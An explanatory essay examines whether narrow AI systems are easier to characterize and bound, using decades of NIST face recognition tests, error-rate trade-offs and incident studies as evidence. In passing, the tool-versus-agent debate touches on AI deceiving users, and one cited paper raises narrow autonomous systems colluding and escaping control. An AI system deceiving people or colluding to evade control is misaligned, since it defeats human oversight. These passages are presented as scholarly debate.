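# Are Narrow AI Systems Easier to Characterize and Bound? The Evidence from Face Recognition Testing

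## What narrow systems are and how face recognition works

A narrow AI system is built and used for a single defined task, such as transcribing speech or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks that its developer never listed in advance. Some researchers would like to see more narrow systems, partly for safety. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) suggest that such systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities, and that their workings may be easier to understand and their properties easier to verify.

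Face recognition lets us check part of that hope. It is a narrow technology widely used on phones, at borders and in police work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tested it for decades. There is a lot of evidence on whether those tests let anyone predict how a face recognition system will fail, and how badly.

### What makes a system narrow

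In European law, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, according to the definition quoted with the AI Act's *Recital 97*. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the law treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computing went into it, according to *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

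The law classifies a model by what it can do. In ordinary speech, "narrow" may instead describe the task, the training data or the use an operator permits, and a system can be narrow in one of these senses but not another.

*Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) compares face matching by AdaFace, a model trained only on faces, with face matching by general models such as CLIP, which links images with text, and GPT-4o, a chatbot model from OpenAI. The task was equally narrow for every model. A company could also make the permitted use narrow by putting GPT-4o inside an app that accepts two passport photographs and returns "same" or "different", but GPT-4o would still be able to write a sonnet or debug a program.

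A model can also capture more information than its narrow task and training data suggest. AdaFace and ArcFace, a similar model, were trained only on face images and identity labels. Yet Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) found in *Unmasking Face Embeddings* that the numbers such models produce carry much more than identity. They fitted a linear transformation from the output of face models to the internal format of CLIP, then searched a collection of faces with phrases like "an old person". On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the best face model scored 0.765, compared with 0.767 for CLIP working directly from the photographs. Without the fitted transformation, the score was about 0.28. CLIP supplied the language, but the information about age and sex had to come from the face model, which was not trained to report either.

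Training only on narrow data may not always work, either. Michaud and colleagues note that today's specialized models are typically general ones that developers have tuned for a particular job. In their artificial puzzle, none of 40 neural networks learned a complex skill from examples of that skill alone, but 27 of 40 learned it when the training data also included the simpler skills it was made of. They call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad body of text. Face recognition looks like another domain where narrow data is enough.

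### Known failures, limited errors and limited harm

To characterize a system is to know how often it fails, in what ways, for whom and under what conditions. To bound it is to give an upper limit, with a reason to believe the limit. But a limit on what? A person who calls a narrow system "well understood" or "contained" may be claiming any of the following:

- People know the system's failures.
- The system's error rate has an upper limit.
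- The harm that the system can do has an upper limit.

None of these guarantees the others, though they are easy to confuse. For example, identical twins are a well-known cause of errors in face recognition. The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes them as an extreme yet realistic source of false matches and puts them at about 0.4 percent of American births. Knowing this does not limit the error rate at any particular door that uses face recognition, because that rate depends on who comes to the door.

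Testers can also bound a system's error rate without knowing much about its failures. If a tester draws 3,000 transactions at random and finds no errors, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000, even without knowing what an error would look like. This bound holds only while future transactions resemble the sample, and much of the dispute over narrow systems is about that condition.

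According to the National Academies, the frequency of errors depends on a system's design and engineering, while their consequences depend on how people use the system. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides on how to read the agency's test results, gives examples. If a casino uses face recognition to spot big spenders and matches the wrong person, a stranger may get free hospitality. If a sports arena makes the same mistake with a watchlist, guards may throw out a bystander or police may detain one, even though the algorithm and its error rate could be identical to the casino's. If an airline's gate fails to recognize a passenger, staff can check a paper boarding pass, which keeps the harm from that kind of error small even if nobody has measured the rate very well.

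### From photograph to score

A face recognition algorithm has three parts, which the National Academies call a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds the face in the image, then typically straightens, crops and shrinks it. The result is often 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs.

The feature extractor is a neural network that turns this small image into a list of numbers called a template, or an embedding. The face models that Rubab and colleagues studied produce 512 numbers per face. Engineers don't decide what each number stands for. They train the network on photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, aiming to place templates of the same person close together and templates of different people far apart. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes one influential method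 that uses sets of three photographs, two of the same person and one of somebody else. Training adjusts the network until the two templates of the same person are closer to each other than to the other person's template, by a set margin.

Kim and colleagues call the result "highly discriminative but opaque". Scars, expression, age and everything else visible go into the same list of numbers, and it is hard to say which of them produced a given match. So even with this narrow system, people learn about the failures by testing, because nobody can work them out from the design.

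The comparator takes two templates and computes a single similarity score. The code for this step is usually simple. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows in space:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and around 0 when their directions are unrelated.

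Face recognition algorithms produce a score instead of a plain yes or no because they can't look for an exact match, as a password check does. No two photographs of a face are identical, because light, expression, head position and camera noise vary. On a set of celebrity photographs, Rubab and colleagues measured an average ArcFace score of 0.49 for two pictures of the same person and 0.08 for pictures of different people. The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.12, so some pairs of strangers score higher than some pairs of pictures of one person.

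Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a pair counts as a match. Patrick Grother, a NIST computer scientist who has long run the agency's face recognition tests, stresses in his teaching slides that the system's owner, rather than the algorithm, sets the threshold to implement a policy.

### One-to-one checks and one-to-many searches

Face recognition uses the same method for two tasks. In one-to-one verification, the system compares a new photograph with the stored photograph of one person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In one-to-many identification, the system takes a photograph of someone whose identity is in question (the probe) and searches for that person in a database of enrolled photographs (the gallery). Identification is harder because the algorithm has to give a low score to every wrong entry in the gallery, and the chance of a mistake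 tends to grow with the number of entries.

One-to-many search has two modes, which the NIST slides illustrate with a made-up list of eight candidates. The most similar face in the gallery scores 3.142, the next 2.998, and the last 0.016. In "lights out" mode, with a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only the top candidate and treats it as the answer. A boarding gate works this way, and staff seldom intervene. In "investigation" mode there is no threshold, so the system returns all eight faces, however weak the resemblance, and a person reviews them.

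Police searches have historically used the investigation mode. If the person in the probe photograph is not in the gallery, the system still returns eight faces, all of the wrong people. Such a search therefore always produces false positives, which a human investigator must rule out.

### Four error rates and a trade-off

Testers use separate names for errors in the two jobs. "At or above" and "below" in this table refer to the threshold.

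| Error rate | Job | What testers count | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | One-to-one | Pairs scoring at or above | Comparisons of two different people |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | One-to-one | Pairs scoring below | Comparisons of one person with himself or herself |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | One-to-many | Searches that return anyone at or above | Searches for people who are not in the gallery |
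| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | One-to-many | Searches that fail to return the right person at or above | Searches for people who are in the gallery |

As the last column shows, each rate has its own denominator, so an FMR of one in 1,000 does not mean that one match in 1,000 is wrong. The rates also depend on which pairs are compared. NIST says testers measuring FMR should compare different people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity, which is a harder test than pairing people at random.

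An invented example with ten one-to-one comparisons shows how the threshold works. The scores are roughly in the range that Rubab and colleagues observed. Five pairs show the same person and score 0.71, 0.62, 0.53, 0.44 and 0.27. The other five show different people and score 0.31, 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01.

| Threshold | False matches | FMR | False non-matches | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
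| 0.20 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.40 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

No threshold classifies all ten pairs correctly, because one pair of photographs of different people scores higher (0.31) than one pair of the same person (0.27). Raising the threshold removes false matches but adds false non-matches. Only a better algorithm or better photographs could separate the two groups of scores.

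In the rows for 0.20 and 0.40, each threshold gets nine pairs out of ten right, so a salesperson could advertise "90 percent accuracy" for either. But one lets an impostor through and the other locks out a legitimate user. This is why Grother said, in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), that a single percentage cannot express the accuracy of a face recognition algorithm. A proper result gives both error rates. Sony and colleagues, for instance, cite a leading algorithm in NIST's tests on visa photographs with an FNMR of 0.0007 at an FMR of 0.0001. It missed seven genuine pairs in 10,000 at a threshold that let through one false pair in 10,000.

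One-to-many search has the same trade-off between FPIR and FNIR. Operators usually set the threshold to meet a target FPIR, perhaps for security or to limit how many candidates human reviewers have to check.

### What a score does not mean

Developers choose their own scales for similarity scores. Some run from 0 to 1, some from 0 to 100 and some from 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a given number can change from one version of an algorithm to the next. NIST warns that "similarity scores cannot be understood as probabilities of match, or non-match", so a score of 0.95 does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that two photographs show the same person.

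The chance that a match is correct depends on how often the person in front of the camera is the person in the reference photograph, so a tidier scale would not solve the problem. Suppose a threshold gives an FMR of one in 1,000 and no false non-matches. A pharmacy uses it to check that the person opening the drug cabinet is the pharmacist on duty. If ten of 10,000 attempts come from impostors, the expected number of false matches is 0.01, and almost every match is correct. A stadium uses the same algorithm and threshold to compare 10,000 camera images with a photograph of one banned fan, who appears in ten of them. The system flags those ten images and, on average, about ten images of other people, so about half the matches are wrong.

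### Why face recognition is a good test case

Few AI tasks are as easy to score as face recognition. Two photographs show the same person or they don't, and a tester with reliable labels knows which. A fairly small set of labeled photographs also provides many test cases. Sony and colleagues compared every photograph with every other in a standard collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. This gave them 242,257 pairs of the same person and more than 87 million pairs of different people, each with a known answer. Testers have no comparable set of answers for scoring a chatbot's legal advice.

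The testing is also independent. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page describes government evaluations of commercial and prototype algorithms, work that began in the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) dates NIST's vendor tests to 2000 and explains that the agency split the program in 2023, separating identity recognition, now covered by the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), from tasks such as age estimation.

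Face recognition is therefore a favorable case for the view that narrow systems are easy to characterize and bound. If people still struggle to predict its failures after so much measurement, there is little reason to assume that less tested narrow systems are predictable. Predicting them successfully would show less about narrow systems in general, since many other narrow tasks have no known correct answers to score against and no testing body like NIST.

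## The positions and the points on which they part

Researchers disagree about how much safer a narrow task makes an AI system. Some think people can know a one-task system thoroughly, because they can count its mistakes and it has no plans of its own. Others reply that a simple task can hide the complexity of the system, which nobody wrote by hand and which is used in messier conditions than it was tested in. Still others think a narrow system can do only limited damage, even if nobody understands it well.

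### Tools without plans

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a charity worried about superhuman AI. The institute seemed to assume that an advanced AI would be an agent pursuing a goal. Karnofsky offered Google Maps as a counterexample. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. The program does not maximize anything by getting the driver to obey, so tricking anyone would serve no purpose.

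Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool and described the difference from an agent as a difference between two sets of instructions:

- Tool: calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. Then show a person that action, its likely effects and the other actions that score well.
- Agent: calculate which action would maximize the quantity, given the data. Then carry it out.

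The calculation is the same in both versions. If programmers can separate it from what the program does with the result, they can choose the tool version. Karnofsky thought this was possible for most or all modern software, including the chess program Rybka and IBM's quiz-playing Watson. He was arguing about future AI with general abilities, and he used narrow software as evidence that a powerful program doesn't need goals of its own.

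The same face recognition algorithm could be used in a tool, in Karnofsky's sense, or in a system that acts on its own output. A police search that lists eight candidates with their scores is a tool, while a boarding gate that opens on a match carries out the action itself.

Karnofsky's argument is about deception and doesn't address ordinary error. He accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. Similarly, a face recognition system can put an innocent stranger at the top of a candidate list without any deception.

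Tools also tend to turn into agents. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said that once a script answers a question reliably, they routinely give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator called this "a natural progression" in automation, and added that long experience and many errors had taught them how to do it without wrecking things.

### Bounded tasks and fixed products

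The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea more fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed that developers could get very broad capabilities from a large collection of AI services, each performing tasks for a client, without building one all-purpose agent. His favorite example is translation, where a system takes in text, returns a translation, and is then done. A good translator may need deep knowledge of history or chemistry, but that knowledge doesn't give it aims in the world.

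One of Drexler's two main reasons for expecting such services to be manageable was that developers can finish training a system and then release a fixed version. Stable products made for specific purposes "lend themselves to extensive pre-deployment testing and validation", whereas a system that kept modifying itself could change until its test results no longer applied.

His other reason is that optimizing an AI system, which means adjusting it to do its task as well and as efficiently as possible, should remove abilities the task doesn't need, because they use memory and computing time. Drexler compared this to designing vehicles, where designers have to trade passenger space against speed. For optimization to have this effect on AI, he said, the objective has to be bounded in time and scope, and developers have to penalize wasted resources and unwanted side effects.

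None of this requires understanding the inside of the network. Drexler called the products of deep learning "notoriously opaque", but argued that people can still know the scope of a system's abilities. In his view, information missing from both a system's training and its inputs will be missing from its outputs, and abilities far from its task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent".

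The face models that Rubab and colleagues studied had learned slightly more than their task required. They had picked up age and sex, which nobody had trained them to report but which are closely related to identity. That fits Drexler's description of a system's scope as "fuzzy, yet bounded". But a limit on scope is different from a limit on errors within the task. A border agency can be confident that its face matcher will never translate text, even if it doesn't know how often the matcher confuses two sisters.

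The argument also depends on how developers build the system. Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, Drexler later judged that his abstract model fit reality "quite well", even though language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". When developers tune a general model for one job, as Michaud and colleagues said is now typical, the model starts with abilities the job doesn't need and may keep them. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, warn police forces that a custom tool built this way may look narrow when it isn't.

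### Errors that people can count

Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, also make a detailed case for truly narrow systems. Developers of such a system define the task in advance and collect examples labeled with the right answer. Training then reduces the gap between the model's answers and the labels, so the developers measure correctness from the start.

This also lets auditors break the error rate down by ethnicity, sex or age, and lets engineers vary the inputs to see which features influenced a result. The output is limited to something like a match score, so a police force can say where the software's contribution ends and an officer's judgment begins. Findings from one deployment apply to others, because the systems perform the same task. Narrow systems are also slow and expensive to build, so there are few enough for regulators and auditors to keep up with.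 Relins and Birks say the record of narrow AI in criminal justice proves that none of this guarantees safety.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, reach a similar view from the side of testing. Evaluators usually test a task-specific system on a holdout set, meaning data that developers kept out of training and for which the answers are known. Such tests can have three good properties:

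- They are targeted, because the system has one job and evaluators can measure how well it does that job.
- They are well scoped, because evaluators can define which inputs the system will receive.
- They are reproducible, because other evaluators with the same data and metrics should get the same result.

The claim about scope is the weakest. It assumes that the system "will only operate within this defined input space", but someone has to enforce that limit, because a face recognition algorithm tested on passport photographs will also run on a blurry still from a security camera.

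### Simple tasks, complicated systems

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, dispute the "functionality assumption", the belief, common even among critics of AI, that deployed AI systems work. They started with a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology led to the reported harm, and sorted the failures into four families. Most of the examples they describe are narrow systems.

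| Kind of failure | Example from Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Impossible task | Researchers announced software to infer "criminality" from a person's face |
| Engineering failure | Idaho based a formula for disability assistance on data so faulty that its developers threw out two-thirds of the records |
| Failure after deployment | Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" images in almost half of one year's face recognition searches |
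| Communication failure | Amazon promoted its face recognition service with thresholds of 80 or 85 percent, then said police should use 95 or 99 percent |

One of their cases involves voice recognition, which is closely related to face recognition. In 2014 BBC journalists found that some international students in Britain had sent other people to take their English exams. The Educational Testing Service, which ran the exams, used voice recognition to look for more cheats. It classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39 percent as "questionable", and the Home Office began canceling visas.

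This was a narrow task with a right answer, since either the student or someone else had spoken. Yet experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent, and the Home Office lacked the expertise to validate the results. If those estimates describe the share of "invalid" verdicts that were wrong, the number of false accusations could have been between about 340 and 10,000.

Whether two photographs show the same person is a simple question, but face recognition systems answer it with much uncertainty, partly because of the images they are given. Photographs may be badly lit or taken with old cameras, and officers upload whatever they have. According to Raji and colleagues, some police departments have even searched with sketches and pictures of celebrities.

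Also, nobody wrote the rule the system follows. An engineer can trace the code of an ordinary program to see why it gave a certain answer. A learned model relies on patterns in its training data, and some of those may be shortcuts that work only on that data. A test shows how the system handles the test photographs, and people have to infer how it will handle others.

The 283 cases show many ways in which narrow systems fail, but not how often they fail, because a database of incidents doesn't count the systems that worked. Several cases even support the view that narrow systems are knowable. Outside researchers tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis and found that it was poorly calibrated for other hospitals. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's service at its default setting and found 28 false matches to a database of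 mugshots. In both cases people could measure the problem once they tried. Amazon had suggested a higher threshold, but in manuals that Raji and colleagues say users didn't read.

The two camps are closer than they look. Wang and colleagues describe what evaluators can learn about a system when its task is narrow, and Raji and colleagues describe what happens when organizations sell and use systems without learning these things. Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar at UCLA, co-wrote both papers.

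Later work suggests that developers often don't explain when their systems will fail. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) reviews papers on AI aids, such as navigation systems for people with visual impairments. Only 32 percent of the papers explained when the system would fail, and 2 percent considered what would happen to the user if it did.

Even careful testers can measure the wrong thing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes how organizations collect data for one purpose and then treat it as evidence for a different claim. For instance, a police force might log how often officers accept the top candidate in a search, but that number depends on the officers' habits as well as the algorithm's accuracy.

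*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A claim that a system is reliable needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. Failure is easy to define for face recognition. Specifying the operating conditions and documenting the evidence are harder, and most of the failures above occurred in those two areas.

### Limited power and limited harm

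Perhaps people can accept not knowing when or how often a narrow AI system will fail, as long as they know what kind of damage to expect. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) proposes a general rule: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." Joke-writing software will sometimes be unfunny, AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients and a Mars rover will drive into a crater. The rule suggests the kind of damage, but not its timing or frequency. A general AI, by contrast, could make "mistakes impacting everything".

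Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that current AI can do harm only with the power that people put directly in its control. If a face matcher can only unlock an umbrella stand, its owner can get by without knowing its error rate.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to narrow systems that act on their own. Such systems might be safe to operate if their limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough. Operators could also restrict what a system can do, for example to driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot. The paper raises the possibility of narrow systems colluding, and it doesn't claim that these limits remove the risk entirely.

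These limits are real, but people choose them, sometimes badly. Raji and colleagues describe a Nest smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could silence with a wave of the hand. Recognizing a wave is a very narrow task, but the company found that other movements could switch the alarm off by accident. There was no failsafe, so the product was dangerous enough to recall. In Michigan, an algorithm called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and at least one of the accused had to file for bankruptcy. Its task was also narrow, and the harm came from the consequences the state attached to its output and the number of people the state used it on.

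All these harms come from mistakes, but a narrow system can also be dangerous because it works. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first risks to whole societies may come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". A malicious expert who wants a new bioweapon needs a model that is very good at biology, and it doesn't matter if the model can't do anything else. A lower error rate makes this kind of harm worse. Drexler agrees that AI services could empower bad actors, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* likewise argues that people can misuse an AI that only answers questions, even if it is safe in itself.

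Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Transformer grants that certain risks, such as loss of control, depend on general AI, and the argument from limited power addresses those risks best. Some of the article's examples also aren't narrow in the relevant sense, such as the flattery of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. But the biology example still shows that narrowness alone doesn't limit how much harm a system can do, because the limit depends on the field. Knowing whether two photographs show the same person doesn't give anyone the means to start a pandemic, although a government could use very accurate face recognition to track its critics.

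### Six questions that divide them

Much of the dispute turns on questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. Can testers measure the errors? Wang and colleagues think so when a task has known answers. The voice recognition case shows that a question can have a right answer without anyone being able to say how often the system gets it.

2. Do averages hide groups? A system can have a low overall error rate because it works well for most people and badly for a few. Relins and Birks see the ability to split the rate by group as a strength of narrow systems. It helps only if testers have enough data on each group and bother to look.

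3. Do error rates survive a change of setting or conditions? Relins and Birks expect findings to carry over because the task stays the same. The sepsis model had the same task at every hospital, and its calibration still didn't carry over.

4. Can anyone limit the worst case? An average over ordinary photographs says little about a person who is trying to fool the system, perhaps with a 3D-printed mask. A useful upper limit would have to cover inputs that an adversary chooses.

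5. Do people catch the errors? Karnofsky's tool is safer than an agent partly because a person sees the answer before anything happens. But in Idaho, the people reviewing appeals against the assistance formula said that questioning its result was "beyond my authority and my expertise".

6. Do general-purpose models do worse on the same counts? Wang and colleagues argue that the three advantages in testing fall away for these models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes failures that range from misleading content to basic reasoning. Yet the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) was able to reuse the four families of failure from Raji and colleagues for general-purpose AI, so the kinds of failure overlap. The difference may lie more in how well people can count them. A fair comparison needs a task that both kinds of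 system can attempt and that has known answers, and face matching is one.

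## What three decades of face recognition tests have measured

Wang and colleagues expect that evaluators can measure a system's errors when its task is narrow and has known answers. US government testers have been trying to do this for face recognition since 1993, and their records are the best evidence that people can characterize a narrow system. But the records cover particular algorithms under particular conditions, and the results depend heavily on both.

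### From FERET to FRTE

The US Department of Defense started the first of these testing programs, Face Recognition Technology (FERET), in 1993. Researchers at the time usually tested their algorithms on their own photographs, which made the algorithms hard to compare. FERET gave them a common set of photographs and rules. *The FERET Verification Testing Protocol for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Rizvi, Phillips and Moon, 1998) describes the rules for one-to-one checks.

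By 2000 companies were selling face recognition, and the government began testing their products in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). More rounds followed in 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2013. From 2002 the tests included searches for people who weren't in the gallery, which let testers count false positives as well as misses. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms* (Grother and Ngan, 2014) reports on the 2013 round, which used mugshots and visa photographs to approximate the results an agency could expect when it checks passport or driving license applications for duplicates.

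Rounds were three or four years apart, so results could be badly out of date before the next ones appeared. In 2017 NIST switched to continuous testing, and Grother and Ngan (2017) drafted the first reports on one-to-one verification in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*. One-to-many search moved to continuous updates in 2019. NIST currently lets a developer submit a new algorithm every four months. The program, now called FRTE, has been interrupted at times, including a pause in 2025 for a system upgrade, which the trade publication Biometric Update covered in *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

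### Sealed software and hidden photographs

To take part, a developer compiles its algorithm into a software library that fits NIST's interface. NIST can feed photographs in and read scores out, but it can't see how the algorithm works. Developers don't disclose their training photographs either.

NIST doesn't train or adjust the software it tests, which stays fixed throughout the test. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, say this matches normal practice, because customers rarely retrain face recognition software on their own data and it stays the same until the next upgrade. The software is therefore the kind of fixed product Drexler had in mind.

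NIST doesn't share its government photographs with developers, so they can't train or practice on them. The main collection for the 2018 search tests held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. NIST added 3.2 million webcam images, 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs, and 90,000 faces from surveillance-style video.

With a public test set, a lab can keep adjusting its algorithm until it scores well, even if it has improved only on those photographs. FRTE makes this much harder but not impossible, since developers see their results and can try again a few months later.

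NIST publishes the results, including poor ones, with the developers' names. Participation is voluntary, free and open to developers anywhere, but they must do well at one-to-one verification before they can enter the search test. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) point out in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that a number of companies claiming to do face recognition did not take part. The published record therefore covers only developers who were willing to have NIST publish their results.

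### How far the errors have fallen

Results from the three decades are hard to compare because the photographs changed along with the algorithms. The cleanest comparison comes from 2018, when NIST exactly repeated its 2013 search test (published in 2014). In both years, the algorithms searched for mugshots in a gallery of 1.6 million people.

| What counted as a miss | Best algorithm, October 2013 | Best algorithm, June 2018 |
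|---|---|---|
| The right person was not among the top 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| The right person was not the top candidate | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| The right person scored below a threshold that held FPIR to one in 1,000 | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Grother and colleagues describe this as a twentyfold reduction in misses. That is about right for the first two rows, which apply to investigators who review a list of candidates. Misses fell only sixfold in the third row, which applies to a system that must usually return nothing when it searches for someone who isn't in its database.

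Progress had been much slower between 2010 and 2013, when the Japanese company NEC reduced its misses by about 30 percent and other active developers reduced theirs by around 10 percent. Developers then replaced their old methods with deep convolutional neural networks, which learn useful image features from training data. Kim and colleagues describe an influential early example, Facebook's DeepFace, which was trained on 4 million images of about 4,000 people. Other developers later trained on photographs of around 10 million people. By 2018, at least 28 developers had an algorithm that beat the best one from 2013.

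Grother's *Face Recognition* (2026) illustrates the change with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2014 scored the pair so low that a threshold that accepted it would also have accepted 48 percent of pairs of different people. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair scores that fewer than one in 2 million pairs of different people would reach.

Improvement continued after 2018. The Denver company ROC, formerly Rank One Computing, is a good example because NIST has tested its algorithms for years. Grother, Ngan and Watson report in *NIST Symposium* that its 2017 algorithm failed to match 28 percent of genuine pairs at an FMR of one in a million, and that by 2023 the figure was below 0.2 percent. In searches of a gallery of 1.6 million people at an FPIR of 1 percent, its miss rate fell from 31 percent in 2018 to under 0.3 percent in 2023.

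When error rates get this low, mistakes in the test itself start to matter. The lowest miss rate in the 2019 report was 0.038 percent, or 58 misses in 154,549 searches. Grother and colleagues examined the errors the algorithms still made and found that some involved people who had aged a lot or whose faces were bruised or bandaged. Others involved profile views, photographs with the wrong name attached, and pictures of objects that weren't faces. Some images contained a second face, such as one printed on a T-shirt.

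Grother and colleagues considered it unfair to include the profile views, wrong names and non-faces in a test of frontal portraits. Removing the known cases of these lowered one NEC algorithm's miss rate on a gallery of 12 million people from 0.31 to 0.13 percent, which means that more than half of its apparent errors had come from faults in the test data.

ROC raised a similar problem in slides from 2025. It said it was unclear what errors remained in benchmarks "that are getting saturated", and asked whether anyone could expect software to succeed on a photograph so poor that every leading algorithm fails on it. The company suggested either removing such photographs or giving developers credit for flagging them. Flagging seems better, at least for a buyer, because the buyer's system will still receive poor photographs after the test.

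### The best results of 2026

NIST reports one-to-one accuracy on several kinds of photographs. The figures below come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary of NIST's results as of October 19, 2026. Neurotechnology competes in the test, but its summary includes the developers that beat it. NIST's table listed one algorithm for each of 451 developers, though not all had a result on every kind of photograph.

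| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
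| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Officers take the border photographs with webcams, often in a hurry and in bad light. The kiosks have no operator, so people in those photographs may be looking down or partly out of the frame.

On the visa and border photographs, the leading algorithm misses 14 genuine pairs in 10,000 while accepting one false pair in a million. Twelve years of aging between mugshots barely affects the best result, although long-term aging was one of the main causes of error in 2018.

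IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm ranked first in most of NIST's one-to-many search scenarios, including searches of a gallery of 12 million people. It also said that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 submission. The announcement doesn't include the error rates themselves, so readers can't tell how many people the system still misses. A 40 percent drop could be from 10 percent to 6 percent or from 0.10 percent to 0.06 percent.

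In February 2023, IDEMIA's algorithm matched 99.88 percent of faces in the test category with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

Grother also added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and had ten algorithms search for it using other photographs of him. They ranked him first with a high score even when he was in shadow or had his head turned 90 degrees. But with one photograph he came first with only a weak score, with another only one algorithm found him, ranking him 15th, and with a third he didn't make the top 50. These results are for only one man's face, but they give some idea of how bad a photograph now has to be for a search to fail.

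### Good algorithms and bad ones

In the 2018 search tests, error rates in a single scenario ranged from a few tenths of 1 percent to more than 50 percent. Grother and colleagues concluded that some developers' algorithms "should not be deployed".

Accuracy still varies widely among algorithms. On border photographs, the best FNMR in October 2026 was 0.28 percent, and the median was 4.70 percent, about 17 times the best. An Iris ID algorithm scored 1.08 percent at the same FMR in an update earlier that year and ranked only 112th, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

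The choice of algorithm matters more for some photographs than for others. The median developer's algorithm makes only about twice as many errors as the leader's when comparing two mugshots. A buyer who tests products on good portraits could therefore conclude that they are all about equally accurate, then find larger differences at a busy border crossing.

The age of the algorithm also matters. Grother lists the use of old algorithms as a risk and advises buyers to write contracts that let them upgrade. A police force still running software from 2014 can't rely on the 2026 results, even if its vendor now leads the rankings.

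These results are consistent with the idea that people can characterize narrow systems, since testing is how we know that the algorithms differ so much. But what we learn from a test applies to a particular version of a particular algorithm, and most of it doesn't carry over to a rival product that does the same narrow task.

### What a test can prove

Security claims often involve very small error rates. Apple, for instance, claims an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID, the system that unlocks its phones. A tester would need many comparisons to check a claim like that.

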